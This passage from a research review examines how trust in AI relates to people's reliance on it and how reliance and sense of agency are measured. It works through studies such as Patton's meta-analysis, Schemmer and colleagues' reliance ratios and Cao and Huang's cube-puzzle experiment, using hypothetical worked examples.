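Patton estimated the correlation between trust and dependence, first in a dissertation and then in a 2024 review with Wickens. The included studies had to measure trust by questionnaire and dependence by behaviour, such as switching a system on or agreeing with its recommendations. The dissertation lists 25 correlations from ten papers, ranging from -0.23 to 0.71, with a weighted mean of 0.15.

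Trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in dependence, a share found by squaring the correlation between them. Suppose a researcher divides users into equal high-trust and low-trust groups, and half of all users follow a piece of advice. If the correlation between group and behaviour is 0.15, then 57.5% of the high-trust group follow the advice, compared with 42.5% of the low-trust group. Guessing from a user's trust rating whether she followed the advice would be right 57.5% of the time, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

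Eight of the 25 correlations are negative, including all three from Lee and Moray's 1992 study. With only 18 participants, none of those three is distinguishable from zero, so they are weak evidence that operators used the automation slightly less the more they trusted it.

The average is rough. The correlation of 0.71 comes from a six-participant experiment by Muir and Moray, whose other six-participant experiment gave -0.16. Five of the 25 correlations, and about half of the participants as Patton counts them, come from one 2020 paper by Chien and colleagues. Without that paper, the weighted mean falls to about 0.10. The studies also used different measures. Some recorded whether people turned a system on, and others recorded whether they agreed with an alarm or with its silence. One paper reported a significant correlation for silence but gave no figure for the nonsignificant correlation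 for alarms, which Patton notes may have distorted the average.

The papers all date from 2022 or earlier and mostly cover alarms, decision aids and automatic controllers. Chatbots give reasons, answer follow-up questions and sound confident, and any of these might strengthen or weaken the link between trust and reliance.

The correlations also compare different people, so they do not show what happens when one person's trust changes. Experiments that vary a system's reliability come closer to showing this. In the studies that Patton reviewed, trust and dependence both rose and fell with the system's reliability. Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose about twice as fast as dependence. The worked example offers one possible explanation. Everyone who notices the improvement can rate the system higher, but only those who come to think it performs better than they do have a reason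 to change what they do. The "twice as fast" figure should be treated with caution, because it depends on how one compares points on a rating scale with a change in behaviour.

Trust was more closely related to checking. People who trusted a system more spent less time looking at it or at the data behind it, with an average correlation of -0.31. This fits Nguyen's idea that trusting something means no longer questioning it. But the average comes from only three correlations, in two papers with 41 participants in total. It leaves out a study of 45 people who could click to see more information before accepting the automation's suggestion. In that study, people with higher trust in the automation clicked more often. Patton argues that clicking and then working through new information takes more effort than glancing at a display, so the two may not be the same kind of behaviour.

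### Reasons to think that trust matters more than this

A correlation of 0.15 is too weak for researchers to use trust ratings as a stand-in for reliance, or the other way round, but it does not show that trust has little effect on what people do.

Three studies that Patton cites found that trust mediates the effect of reliability on dependence. People trusted a more reliable system more, and this rise in trust statistically accounted for some of the rise in dependence. This is evidence that trust contributes to dependence, but the experimenters varied the system's reliability, not people's trust. People who repeatedly see an alarm prove right may learn to obey it and also come to rate it highly, without either causing the other.

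Noisy measurement could also make the relationship look weaker than it is. People answer questionnaires carelessly, and a few dozen decisions give only a rough idea of how much someone relies on a system. This random error pulls correlations towards zero. If noise made up 30% of the variation in each measure, a true correlation of 0.21 would appear as 0.15. But noise alone is unlikely to hide a strong relationship, because it would have to make up 70% of the variation in both measures for a true correlation of 0.5 to appear as 0.15.

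A narrow range of trust is a more serious problem. Participants in an experiment often use the same system, with the same error rate, for about an hour, so they may end up trusting it to a similar degree. In the earlier example, users rely whenever *a* is greater than *s*, with *s* anywhere from 0.5 to 1. If their trust varies only between 0.7 and 0.8, the correlation between trust and reliance falls from 0.58 to about 0.12, even though every user still follows the same rule. An average correlation of 0.15 is therefore compatible with people always choosing whichever source they trust more.

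Trust probably varies more outside the laboratory, from people who ask a chatbot about everything to people who think chatbots make things up, so the correlation there could be higher than Patton's average. But effort, habit and employers' rules also vary more there, which would lower it.

### People who prefer human advice but follow an AI's

The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, of City St George's, University of London, tested whether people who prefer human advice resist advice from an AI. *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do You Hate Neural Networks?"; Antipov, 2026) reports on their three experiments, with more than 1,250 participants. When first asked, most participants said they would prefer financial advice from a human. Participants then looked at investment options and made a provisional decision, with real money to win or lose. They then received a recommendation from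 a human or an AI, chosen at random, and could change the amount they invested. In all three experiments, the AI's advice changed the amounts people invested about as much as human advice did.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) gives more detail on two experiments of the same design, with 138 and 578 participants. These were probably the first two of the three. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), and the average in the first experiment was 56.78. They then played a 32-round investment game, with advice in every round. On average, they moved 43% of the way from their first answer towards the advice. Someone who had planned to invest £100 and was advised to invest £200 would have settled on £143.

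Preferences had some effect, as people who strongly preferred one kind of advisor took more of that advisor's advice. But the best predictor of whether people took advice from a source was whether they intended to. This fits the sequence that Lee and See borrowed from Ajzen and Fishbein, in which an attitude affects behaviour through an intention.

Musso and Kappes also looked at trust in one of the three experiments. According to Antipov, participants who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human advisor, but they were no less willing to take the AI's recommendations. The researchers suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with the quality of a particular piece of advice. For example, someone who objects to AI because of its effect on jobs may still find its advice about a bond sensible.

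The researchers did not check whether the advice was accurate or profitable, so the experiments cannot show whether the sceptics were right to follow it. But they cast doubt on the idea that disliking AI protects people from its influence. Sceptics who assume they are protected may even check advice less carefully as a result, although the experiments did not test this.

These experiments gave every participant the AI's advice, whereas people usually choose whether to seek advice. Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, ran three investment experiments with 1,176 people, who followed ChatGPT's recommendations more than those from a financial professional. Yet when participants were free to pick an advisor, most picked the professional. Trust may therefore affect whether people consult an AI more than it affects what they do with its advice once they have read it. Someone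 who never consults an AI does not rely on it, but an experiment that gives everyone the advice cannot detect this.

Some studies find that human advice has more influence than AI advice. Roberts's participants gave more weight to investment advice that appeared to come from a human. The meta-analysis that the American Marketing Association describes found a strong preference for human advice among people who had to decide whether to act on it. Musso and Kappes found equal influence three times, with more participants than Roberts, which counts in favour of their result. But they tested only investment decisions, where people may expect a computer to be good with numbers, while a meta-analysis draws on many kinds of decision.

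Higher trust also does not guarantee more influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or without any advice. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisors, but also as more sycophantic. The chatbots offered more facts and more often gave reasons for their recommendations. But donations did not differ across the three conditions. Human advice had no effect either, so the result may have more to do with donations than with AI. How much to give depends partly on what the donor cares about, so she can think a chatbot is better informed than she is and still see no reason to change the amount.

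## How trust, reliance and control are measured

Patton's average correlation of 0.15 between trust and dependence partly reflects how researchers chose to measure them. Researchers have several established measures of both trust and dependence, but they have no standard way to measure whether people control their own decisions, and few researchers try to measure this.

### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire for trust in AI dates from 2000, when Jian, Bisantz and Drury developed it for automated systems. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues found that trust and distrust ratings were almost perfect opposites, with a correlation of about -0.95, and concluded that they measure a single attitude. If so, a researcher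 can reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12 into one trust score.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether this works for AI. They showed each of 1,485 people in the United States two short videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, with the AI performing well in one and badly in the other. The good version of the chatbot answered that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, and the bad version answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Participants filled in the questionnaire after each video, with "AI" in place of "system".

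The questionnaire clearly distinguished good AI from bad. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, while average distrust was 2.31 and 4.81. But a single attitude explained the ratings poorly. Trust and distrust had a correlation of only -0.70, and a statistical model with two separate attitudes fitted the ratings better than a model with one. The two-attitude model met the usual standard on two indices of fit but missed it on a third common index, where it scored 0.103 and should have been below 0.06. The single-attitude model scored 0.157 on that index. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) notes that Spain and colleagues had also found two factors in 2008, when they tested the questionnaire on automation.

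A combined score can hide large differences between people. Suppose someone who has never used a chatbot gives all 12 statements a 2 because she has no reason to feel strongly. Someone else, who has used one for years, loves its poems but has caught it inventing references, so he gives every statement a 6. Once the distrust statements are reverse-scored, their combined scores are 3.7 and 4.3, both close to the midpoint of 4. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report separate averages for trust and distrust.

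It is less clear that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. Some people tend to rate any statement highly, which makes positive and negative statements look less opposed than they are. Researchers have found misleading factors of this kind in questionnaires about usability and website design. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but argue that there are theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust and that the two related differently to people's emotions. Trust correlated at 0.41 with positive emotions and -0.32 with negative ones, while distrust correlated at -0.17 and 0.46. However, a habit of giving high ratings could also produce this pattern, because it pushes all four correlations upwards. Reporting two scores is sensible either way, because readers cannot recover them from a combined score.

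Participants in this study only watched videos, so they had nothing to lose if the AI failed. Trust, as Lee and See define it, requires some vulnerability, and people might answer differently about a car they were sitting in.

Many researchers ask a single question instead, such as "How much do you trust this AI?" This is quick enough to repeat after every decision, unlike a 12-item questionnaire. But a careless answer distorts the result more when there are no other answers to average it with, and researchers cannot check whether people answer consistently. People may also interpret "trust" differently, with one person thinking of the AI's accuracy and another of its intentions. Scharowski and colleagues add that researchers often write such questions for one study only, which makes results hard to compare. This problem is milder with standard questionnaires, but in more than half of publications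 researchers change the wording to suit their topic, and few check that the new version is still valid.

Other researchers treat behaviour as a measure of trust instead of using questionnaires. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, a position paper on AI that explains its outputs, compare two studies that measured "trust" in different ways. Lai and Tan measured the share of the AI's predictions that people followed, and found that explanations increased it. Cheng and colleagues used a questionnaire and found that explanations had no effect on the score. Both results could be true of the same people. The position paper recommends using questionnaires for trust and behaviour for reliance, and suggests measuring both. Zhang and Nobile (2025), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, did so and found that the questionnaire and behavioural results differed substantially,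 although they call the behaviour "demonstrated trust".

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Suppose the designer has to judge whether each of 100 contract clauses is safe to sign. She answers yes or no, sees the chatbot's answer, and then answers again. Her first answers are right for 70 clauses and the chatbot's are right for 80.

| Who is right at first | Clauses | What the designer does next | Right at the end |
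|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 55 | Keeps her answer | 55 |
| Only the chatbot | 25 | Switches in 20, keeps her answer in 5 | 20 |
| Only the designer | 15 | Switches in 9, keeps her answer in 6 | 6 |
| Neither | 5 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

Two simple measures describe how closely she follows the chatbot:

Agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all final answers

Switch rate = disagreements in which the user adopts the AI's answer ÷ all disagreements

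Her agreement rate is 89%, because she agreed with the chatbot on 60 clauses from the start and switched to its answer on 29 more. If she had ignored the chatbot, she would still have agreed with it 60% of the time. The switch rate leaves out this initial agreement. Hers is 72.5%, because she switched in 29 of the 40 disagreements.

Neither measure accounts for whether the chatbot was right. With the same agreement rate and switch rate, she could have finished with as few as 69 right answers or as many as 91, depending on which 29 answers she switched.

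Numerical answers, such as estimates of a price, need a different measure, because people can move part of the way towards the advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means that someone ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it. Musso's investors, who moved 43% of the way, had an average weight of 0.43. Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down in their appendix. An average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone went halfway, or that half of the people adopted the advice and the rest ignored it. The weight can also be extreme when the first answer is close to the advice. Someone who estimates £199, reads an estimate of £200 and settles on £205 has a weight of 6.

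### Correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones

To find out whether people follow an AI at the right times, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected by following the AI ÷ cases in which only the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite the AI ÷ cases in which only the user was right

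The designer switched to the chatbot's answer on 20 of the 25 clauses that only the chatbot had right, so her relative AI reliance is 0.8. She kept her own answer on 6 of the 15 clauses that only she had right, so her relative self-reliance is 0.4. The ratios leave out the 60 clauses on which she and the chatbot agreed, because nobody can tell whether she was relying on it or on herself.

The ratios also show whether she did better than the chatbot alone. She gained 6 right answers by keeping her own answer when the chatbot was wrong (0.4 × 15) and lost 5 by keeping it when the chatbot was right (0.2 × 25), so she finished with 81 right answers to the chatbot's 80. Her result just meets Schemmer and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance, which requires the person with the AI to do better than either would alone.

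Other ways of using the same chatbot would give these results:

| User | Agreement rate | Switch rate | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the chatbot | 60% | 0% | 0 | 1 | 70% |
| Tosses a coin at each disagreement | 80% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| The designer | 89% | 72.5% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 81% |
| Copies every answer | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 80% |
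| Always knows who is right | 85% | 62.5% | 1 | 1 | 95% |

The user who always knows who is right agrees with the chatbot less often than the designer does. In the first, second and fourth rows, where users pay no attention to whether the chatbot is right, the ratios add up to 1. This is true of anyone who switches at random. For example, someone who randomly switches 30% of the time will correct about 30% of her wrong answers and keep about 70% of her right ones. Only a total above 1 suggests that someone can tell good advice from bad, and the designer's total is 1.2.

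In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 200 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. The reviews were chosen so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Without explanations, participants corrected 30% of their wrong answers and kept 72% of their right ones. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the two ratios add up to 1.02, and people who switched 30% of the time without any idea of who was right would average 1.00. When the AI highlighted the words behind its prediction, participants corrected 39% of their wrong answers and kept 69% of their right ones. The total of 1.08 is slightly better, although the rise from 30% to 39% was only borderline significant.

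Participants who trusted the AI more corrected more of their wrong answers but kept fewer of their right ones, though both links were weak. This is consistent with trust making people switch answers more often without making them better at choosing when to switch.

The ratios need a lot of data. With 16 reviews, each person's ratio is calculated from about four decisions, so a single decision can change it by 25 percentage points. The ratios also compare people on different questions. An expert's relative AI reliance depends only on the few questions she got wrong, which may be unusually hard.

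Asking people for a first answer before they see the AI's may also change what they do. Schemmer and colleagues note that people who have already worked through a problem may react differently to advice, and may stick to their first answer because they have committed to it. This could explain why participants in their study switched answers so rarely. Experiments that ask for a first answer may therefore underestimate how much people rely on AI when they see its answer straight away.

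### Relying too often or in the wrong cases

People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should rely on it more. Yet when researchers look for the source of the errors, they often find that people accepted wrong advice, which suggests they should rely on it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that these conflicting conclusions come from confusing how often people follow an AI with whether they follow it in the right cases.

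They compare the person's score with three others. The *baseline* is the score from always following whichever of the two is better on average. For the designer, this is the chatbot's 80. The *benchmark* is the best score that a perfectly rational person could expect with the same information. The third score is what this rational person could expect if she had to switch exactly as often as the real person did. From these, Guo and colleagues calculate two losses:

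Reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's switch rate) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Discrimination loss = (best score at the person's switch rate − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Suppose the contracts contain enough information to tell who is right about every clause. The benchmark is then 95, since both are wrong about 5 clauses. A perfect judge would switch 25 times, but the designer switched 29. Even if she had chosen the best 29 clauses to switch on, the 4 extra switches would have lost her 4 right answers, for a score of 91. She lost another 10 by switching on the wrong clauses.

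But suppose she can't tell who is right about each clause and must decide using only her own confidence. Say she felt sure in 20 of the 40 disagreements and was right in 12 of them. In the other 20 she felt unsure, and was right in only 3. Her best strategy is to keep her answer when she feels sure and switch when she doesn't, which gives her 84 right answers. To switch 29 times, she would also have to switch on 9 clauses where she felt sure, which would lower her expected score to 82.2.

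| | The contracts show who is right | Her confidence is the only clue |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 95 | 84 |
| Best score at her switch rate | 91 | 82.2 |
| Actual score | 81 | 81 |
| Baseline | 80 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 27% | 45% |
| Discrimination loss | 67% | 30% |

Her behaviour is the same in both columns, but in the first she should mainly learn to judge clauses better, while in the second she should mainly switch less often. This kind of analysis therefore depends on what information the researcher thinks people could have used. Guo and colleagues mostly used a benchmark that treats every case as knowable, but report that a less demanding one supported the same conclusions.

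Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a warning to trust the AI less would have helped little.

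In Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by adding their own judgement to its predictions. Telling participants how accurate the AI was reduced discrimination loss more than highlighting words in the reviews did, but reliance loss was similar with both.

### Three ways to count overreliance

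In their review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance. Ten experiments took what they call the traditional view, which compares only the AI's advice with the final answer. Ten took Schemmer and colleagues' view, which also considers the first answer but leaves out cases of initial agreement. The remaining two took the "dominance" view of Cabitza and colleagues, which asks whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision. The three views describe the designer's 100 clauses as follows:

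| What happened | Clauses | Traditional | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right, she keeps her answer | 55 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| She corrects a wrong answer | 20 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| She keeps a wrong answer | 5 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
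| She abandons a right answer | 9 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| She keeps a right answer | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Both wrong, she keeps her answer | 5 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

On the dominance view, overreliance can be good, which conflicts with how most researchers use the word. The measured rate also depends on the definition. The chatbot was wrong about 20 clauses and the designer finally agreed with it on 14 of them, so the traditional measure puts her overreliance at 70%. Schemmer and colleagues would count only the 15 of those clauses that she had right at first. She abandoned her correct answer on 9 of them, or 60%. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides the 9 by all 40 disagreements, which gives 22.5%. Guo and colleagues instead use the term for switching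 more often than a rational person would. Readers comparing overreliance rates across papers therefore need to check what each paper divided by.

Final accuracy was the most common measure in the review, used in 16 of the 22 experiments. Thirteen measured overreliance but only eight measured underreliance, so researchers may learn more about people who believe an AI too readily than about people who reject good advice. Twenty experiments tested laypeople or crowd workers, often on tasks that had little to do with their expertise.

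Like Liao's grid, all these formulas work only if an answer is either right or wrong and people either accept or reject it. If the designer keeps half of a suggested clause and rewrites the rest, it isn't obvious whether she has switched.

### Signs that a user is in control

Researchers can easily check whether a user has the final say, because that depends on how the researchers or a company set up the system. But all three views in the review assume that the person makes the final decision, so having the final say cannot distinguish one participant from another. A user who copies every answer also has the final say, so having it doesn't show that the user exercised it.

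A first answer gives some evidence that the user formed her own judgement, but she might have clicked at random to reach the AI's answer. Schemmer and colleagues' participants were right about 55% of the time before they saw any advice, on a task where guessing would give 50%. Many of their first answers may have been little more than guesses, and someone who sticks to a guess has not shown much control over the decision. Researchers can look for signs of a real judgement, such as accuracy above chance or a reason the user wrote down before seeing the AI's answer.

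Researchers can also record how long users spend on an AI's output and where they look, but neither measure shows conclusively whether they examined it. A user who spends five minutes on a page may have been away from the screen for most of that time, and an expert may need only a few seconds to see that the output is fine. Planted errors test this more directly, but careful readers sometimes miss them, and users who already know the answer can spot them without much checking. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers often try to make people engage more with AI advice but barely measure whether they do, and that few studies measure whether people lose agency.

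A user's reasons are even harder to observe. Researchers can ask people to think aloud or to explain their choices afterwards, but people may give good reasons that played no part in their decision.

### The feeling of being the author

Psychologists measure the sense of agency in two main ways. The simpler way is to ask people after an action whether they felt in control or caused the outcome. This captures a considered judgement, but *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns that people may give the answer they think the experimenter wants. They may also believe what they are told. In an experiment by Obhi and Hall, described in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, people who shared a task with a computer reported agency when the researchers told them that they had caused the outcome.

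The other way measures the feeling of control indirectly, through people's perception of time. When people press a key and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they tend to perceive the two events as closer together than they were. Psychologists call this intentional binding, and many treat it as a sign that people feel they caused the tone. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes one version, in which participants watch a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds and report where it was when they pressed the key or heard the tone. Researchers compare these reports with reports from trials in which the key press or the tone happened alone. If someone reports the key press 15 milliseconds later when a tone follows it, and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier when a key press causes it, the perceived interval has shrunk by 60 milliseconds. A quicker version asks people to estimate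 the delay.

Time estimates and direct questions can give different results about a person's sense of agency. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency*, by Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, describes experiments in which participants instructed a computer, which then acted and produced an outcome. Their time estimates suggested that they felt agency over the computer's initial action but not over the final outcome. When asked, however, they judged that they had caused the outcome if it was meaningful and their instruction was specific. Someone who tells an AI agent to book a flight might similarly accept that she caused the booking without having felt that she made it.

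Psychologists also dispute whether binding measures agency. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* (2012) found that, contrary to what many had assumed, binding did not depend on the brain's predictions about the effects of a movement, but it left the link between binding and agency open. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites studies in which binding was about as strong without an intended action as with one, and argues that earlier studies suggesting otherwise had flawed methods. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* cites research suggesting that binding comes from a perceived link between cause and effect, or from factors such as attention and predictability. If so, people might show binding for any event they see as a cause, whether or not they feel responsible for it.

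Even if binding is valid, it suits key presses and tones better than decisions about contracts. The designer may think about a clause for ten minutes and not learn for a year whether she chose well, so there is no short interval for her to misjudge. Researchers who study AI advice will probably have to rely mostly on self-reports, despite their flaws. In robotics, where a person and a machine often steer together, *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) proposes a "disagreement angle" that a computer can calculate during the task. This captures only one aspect of the sense of agency, and according to the paper, there is no known method for estimating the whole of it in real time.

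### Identical answers with different degrees of control

Accuracy is a poor measure of how much control a user has. The user who copies every answer gets 80 clauses right, ten more than the user who ignores the chatbot. People can also feel less in control as their results improve. Didion and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a lot of help from a computer reduced people's sense of agency, even when it helped them reach their goals.

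Schemmer and colleagues' ratios don't measure control either. A second designer could give the same first and final answers as the first for all 100 clauses. The first designer reads the chatbot's reasons and switches when they mention something she had missed. The second is in a hurry and switches whenever the chatbot's reply is longer than a paragraph, which happens to work fairly well because the chatbot tends to write more when it is right. Both had a first answer and the final say, and their agreement rate, switch rate, ratios and accuracy are the same, but only the first designer weighed any reasons. The second might even report feeling more in control, since she never noticed how much she had missed.

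A researcher could tell the two designers apart by having the chatbot give the same reasons at greater length, which should not affect their decisions. The first designer would mostly make the same decisions, while the second would start to change her decisions on clauses she had judged correctly.

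## An experiment that varied task difficulty and AI accuracy together

How much a person gains by relying on an AI depends on how well they would do alone and how good the AI is. Cao and Huang varied both in one experiment, published in 2022, before chatbots came into wide use. Their AI showed participants a finished answer beside their own, and they could copy the AI's answer, use part of it or ignore it. The AI didn't give reasons or answer questions.

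### A puzzle with an easy and a hard view

Participants saw a picture of a structure made of 15 coloured cubes and had to work out how it would look from above or from below. They answered by colouring squares in a four-by-four grid. The researchers filled in one corner square to show which way round the answer should go. The correct answer always had nine coloured squares and seven white ones, though participants did not know this.

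Each participant first tried one puzzle of each kind without the AI. On average, participants got 99% of the squares right for the view from above and 49% for the view from below, which requires an extra mental rotation. The second score is slightly below the 50% that a participant would have got by leaving the whole grid white apart from the given corner.

Participants then did ten puzzles with an AI, alternating between the easy and the hard view. Each person was randomly assigned one of three AIs and wasn't told how accurate it was. The perfect AI got every square right. The nearly perfect AI got one square wrong in four of its ten grids, so 97.5% of its squares were right. The poor AI made at least four mistakes in every grid, sometimes because it had rotated the answer, and got 49.4% of squares right. In all three groups, participants saw the AI's grid only after they had filled in four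 squares, whether correctly or not. They never learned whether their answers were correct. After each puzzle, they rated their trust in the AI's suggestion, their reliance on it and their confidence in their own answer from 1 to 7. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

Cao and Huang recruited 42 people. Two left the room partway through and five moved too much for the eye tracker to follow. That left 35 people and 347 puzzles, with 14 people using the perfect AI, 10 the nearly perfect one and 11 the poor one.

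| | Perfect AI | Nearly perfect AI | Poor AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares the AI got right | 100% | 97.5% | 49.4% |
| Squares participants got right, easy view | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| Squares participants got right, hard view | 98% | 84% | 75% |
| Squares on which participants agreed with the AI | 98% | 90% | 55% |
| Stated trust (1 to 7) | 6.19 | 4.29 | 2.30 |
| Stated reliance (1 to 7) | 4.68 | 3.58 | 2.53 |

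The groups were small, so some of the differences could be due to chance. For example, when the results for both views are combined, participants with the nearly perfect AI were not significantly less accurate than those with the perfect AI, nor significantly more accurate than those with the poor AI.

A few errors had a large effect on trust. The nearly perfect AI was only 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the perfect one, but participants rated their trust in it 1.9 points lower. The poor AI was 48 percentage points less accurate than the nearly perfect one, but trust fell by only another 2.0 points. Participants may have judged the AI by whole grids instead of single squares. Out of ten grids, the perfect AI produced ten without errors, the nearly perfect AI six, and the poor AI none. The trust ratings look much more proportionate to these counts than to the accuracy percentages.

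### Agreement without reliance

Cao and Huang used agreement with the AI, counted square by square, as one measure of reliance. But agreement falls when an AI gets worse, even if nobody is using it. Someone who ignored the AI and solved every puzzle perfectly would have agreed with the perfect AI on 100% of squares, the nearly perfect AI on 97.5% and the poor AI on 49.4%. The observed figures were not far from these, at 98%, 90% and 55%. Most of the fall in agreement could therefore have occurred without any change in reliance.

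On the easy view, agreement with the perfect AI doesn't show whether participants relied on it, because they got 99% of squares right in practice and would have matched it almost everywhere without looking at it. The same level of agreement on the hard view is much stronger evidence of reliance, because few people could have produced those answers alone. The researchers expected people to rely more on the AI when the puzzle was harder, but found no overall rise in agreement. Agreement with the perfect AI could hardly have risen, because it was already close to its maximum on the easy view.

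The same laboratory later accepted part of this criticism. In *Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance*, Cao, Ke and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same 347 puzzles and conceded that agreement can be incidental. They also tried to predict final agreement from what participants had done by halfway through a puzzle. The strongest predictor was how closely the participant's squares already matched the AI's grid when it appeared. Because the paper reuses the original data, it does not test whether the original results would hold up with new participants.

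It is also hard to say how much the AI helped. Participants with the poor AI got 75% of squares right on the hard view, compared with 49% in practice, and Cao and Huang conclude that people benefited even from inaccurate suggestions. They may be right, as one participant reported using the AI's orientation but not its colours, some of which looked wrong. But no group did the main puzzles without an AI, and people may have improved simply because they had already done one practice puzzle. Cao and Huang found no significant improvement over the ten main puzzles in the squares people filled in before the AI's grid appeared, which makes slow learning less likely but doesn't rule out a quick gain after the first attempt.

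Comparisons between the three groups are safer because participants were randomly assigned to an AI. On the hard view, participants with the perfect AI got 98% of squares right and those with the poor AI got 75%. A gap this large suggests that people relied a good deal on the perfect AI's grids, were misled by the poor AI's, or both.

### Whether participants kept control

Cao and Huang conclude that participants tended to keep their agency, particularly when the task was easy and when the AI was poor or inconsistent. They inferred this from the participants' accuracy and from how agreement with the AI fell as its performance got worse, and did not measure agency itself.

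The results for the poor AI support this best. Anyone who copied its grids would have got about 49% of squares right, but participants got 94% on the easy view and 75% on the hard one. They must have rejected many of its mistakes or never adopted them.

The experiment has no comparable test for the perfect AI, because participants would have scored 100% whether they copied its grids or checked them. Independence could be detected only where the AI made mistakes, which may be part of why participants seemed more independent of the poor AI.

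Participants' written descriptions of their strategies are more direct evidence. Of the 24 who mentioned the AI, 18 said they finished the puzzle themselves and then compared their answer with the AI's. They formed their own judgement before considering the AI's, which is part of what agency requires.

The eye-tracking data suggest that they did this mainly on the easy view. Cao and Huang divided the time after the AI's grid appeared into two halves. On the easy view, participants spent 9% of their looking time on the AI's grid in the first half and about 17% in the second, which fits with finishing first and checking afterwards. On the hard view, they spent 17% in both halves, so they probably consulted the AI while still working out their own answer. They may still have been in control, because people can use a suggestion to help them think. The timing is better evidence for the claim about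 easy tasks than the agreement rate is.

The design of the experiment may itself have protected people's independence. Cao and Huang delayed the AI's grid because they wanted participants to form an opinion before seeing it. Since every participant had to wait, nobody knows whether they would have been as independent if the grid had appeared at once, as a chatbot's answer does when a user pastes in a question she hasn't thought about. (Other experiments have tested such two-step workflows directly.)

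Starting alone may also have led some participants to stick with their first four squares, which on the hard view were often little better than guesses. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) found that people's reliance on the AI in a skin cancer screening task varied with their initial decision.

### When independence made answers worse

Participants with the nearly perfect AI would have done better on the hard view by copying its grids. These were 97.5% correct on both views, but participants got only 84% of the squares right on the hard one, a difference of about two squares per grid on average. Cao and Huang note only briefly that more trust would have improved performance here.

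On the hard view, participants' answers differed from the AI's on 17% of squares, or about 2.7 squares per grid, but the AI got only 0.4 squares per grid wrong on average. Even if participants had corrected all its errors, they would still have got about 2.3 squares per grid wrong that the AI had right.

Ignoring or overruling the AI lowered accuracy only when participants were weak at the task and the AI was strong. Among the other groups, those with the nearly perfect AI matched its accuracy on the easy view. Those with the poor AI were more accurate than if they had copied it, by about 26 percentage points on the hard view and 45 on the easy view.

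Cao and Huang suggest that the AI's occasional errors made people cautious, and so more hesitant to trust it when the task was hard. The order of the puzzles fits this explanation. The nearly perfect AI made its errors in the second, third, seventh and eighth puzzles. Because easy and hard views alternated, by the end of the third puzzle every participant had seen it make a mistake on an easy view, where they could have spotted it. They may then have carried their suspicion to the hard view, where they couldn't tell a mistake from a correct square that looked wrong.

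Participants may also have overrated their own answers, as the loan officer did. Their average confidence across all three groups was 5.34 out of 7 on the hard view and 6.10 on the easy view. They knew that the hard view was harder, but without feedback they could not find out how often they were wrong.

However, only ten people used the nearly perfect AI, so a few of them could have produced most of the gap. If seven had scored 97% on the hard view and the other three had averaged 54%, slightly more than people scored in practice, the group would have averaged 84%. Cao and colleagues single out two of the ten because their agreement with the AI varied much more from puzzle to puzzle than other people's did. The result may therefore reflect a few people who often disagreed with the AI rather than a general reluctance to trust an AI that sometimes errs.

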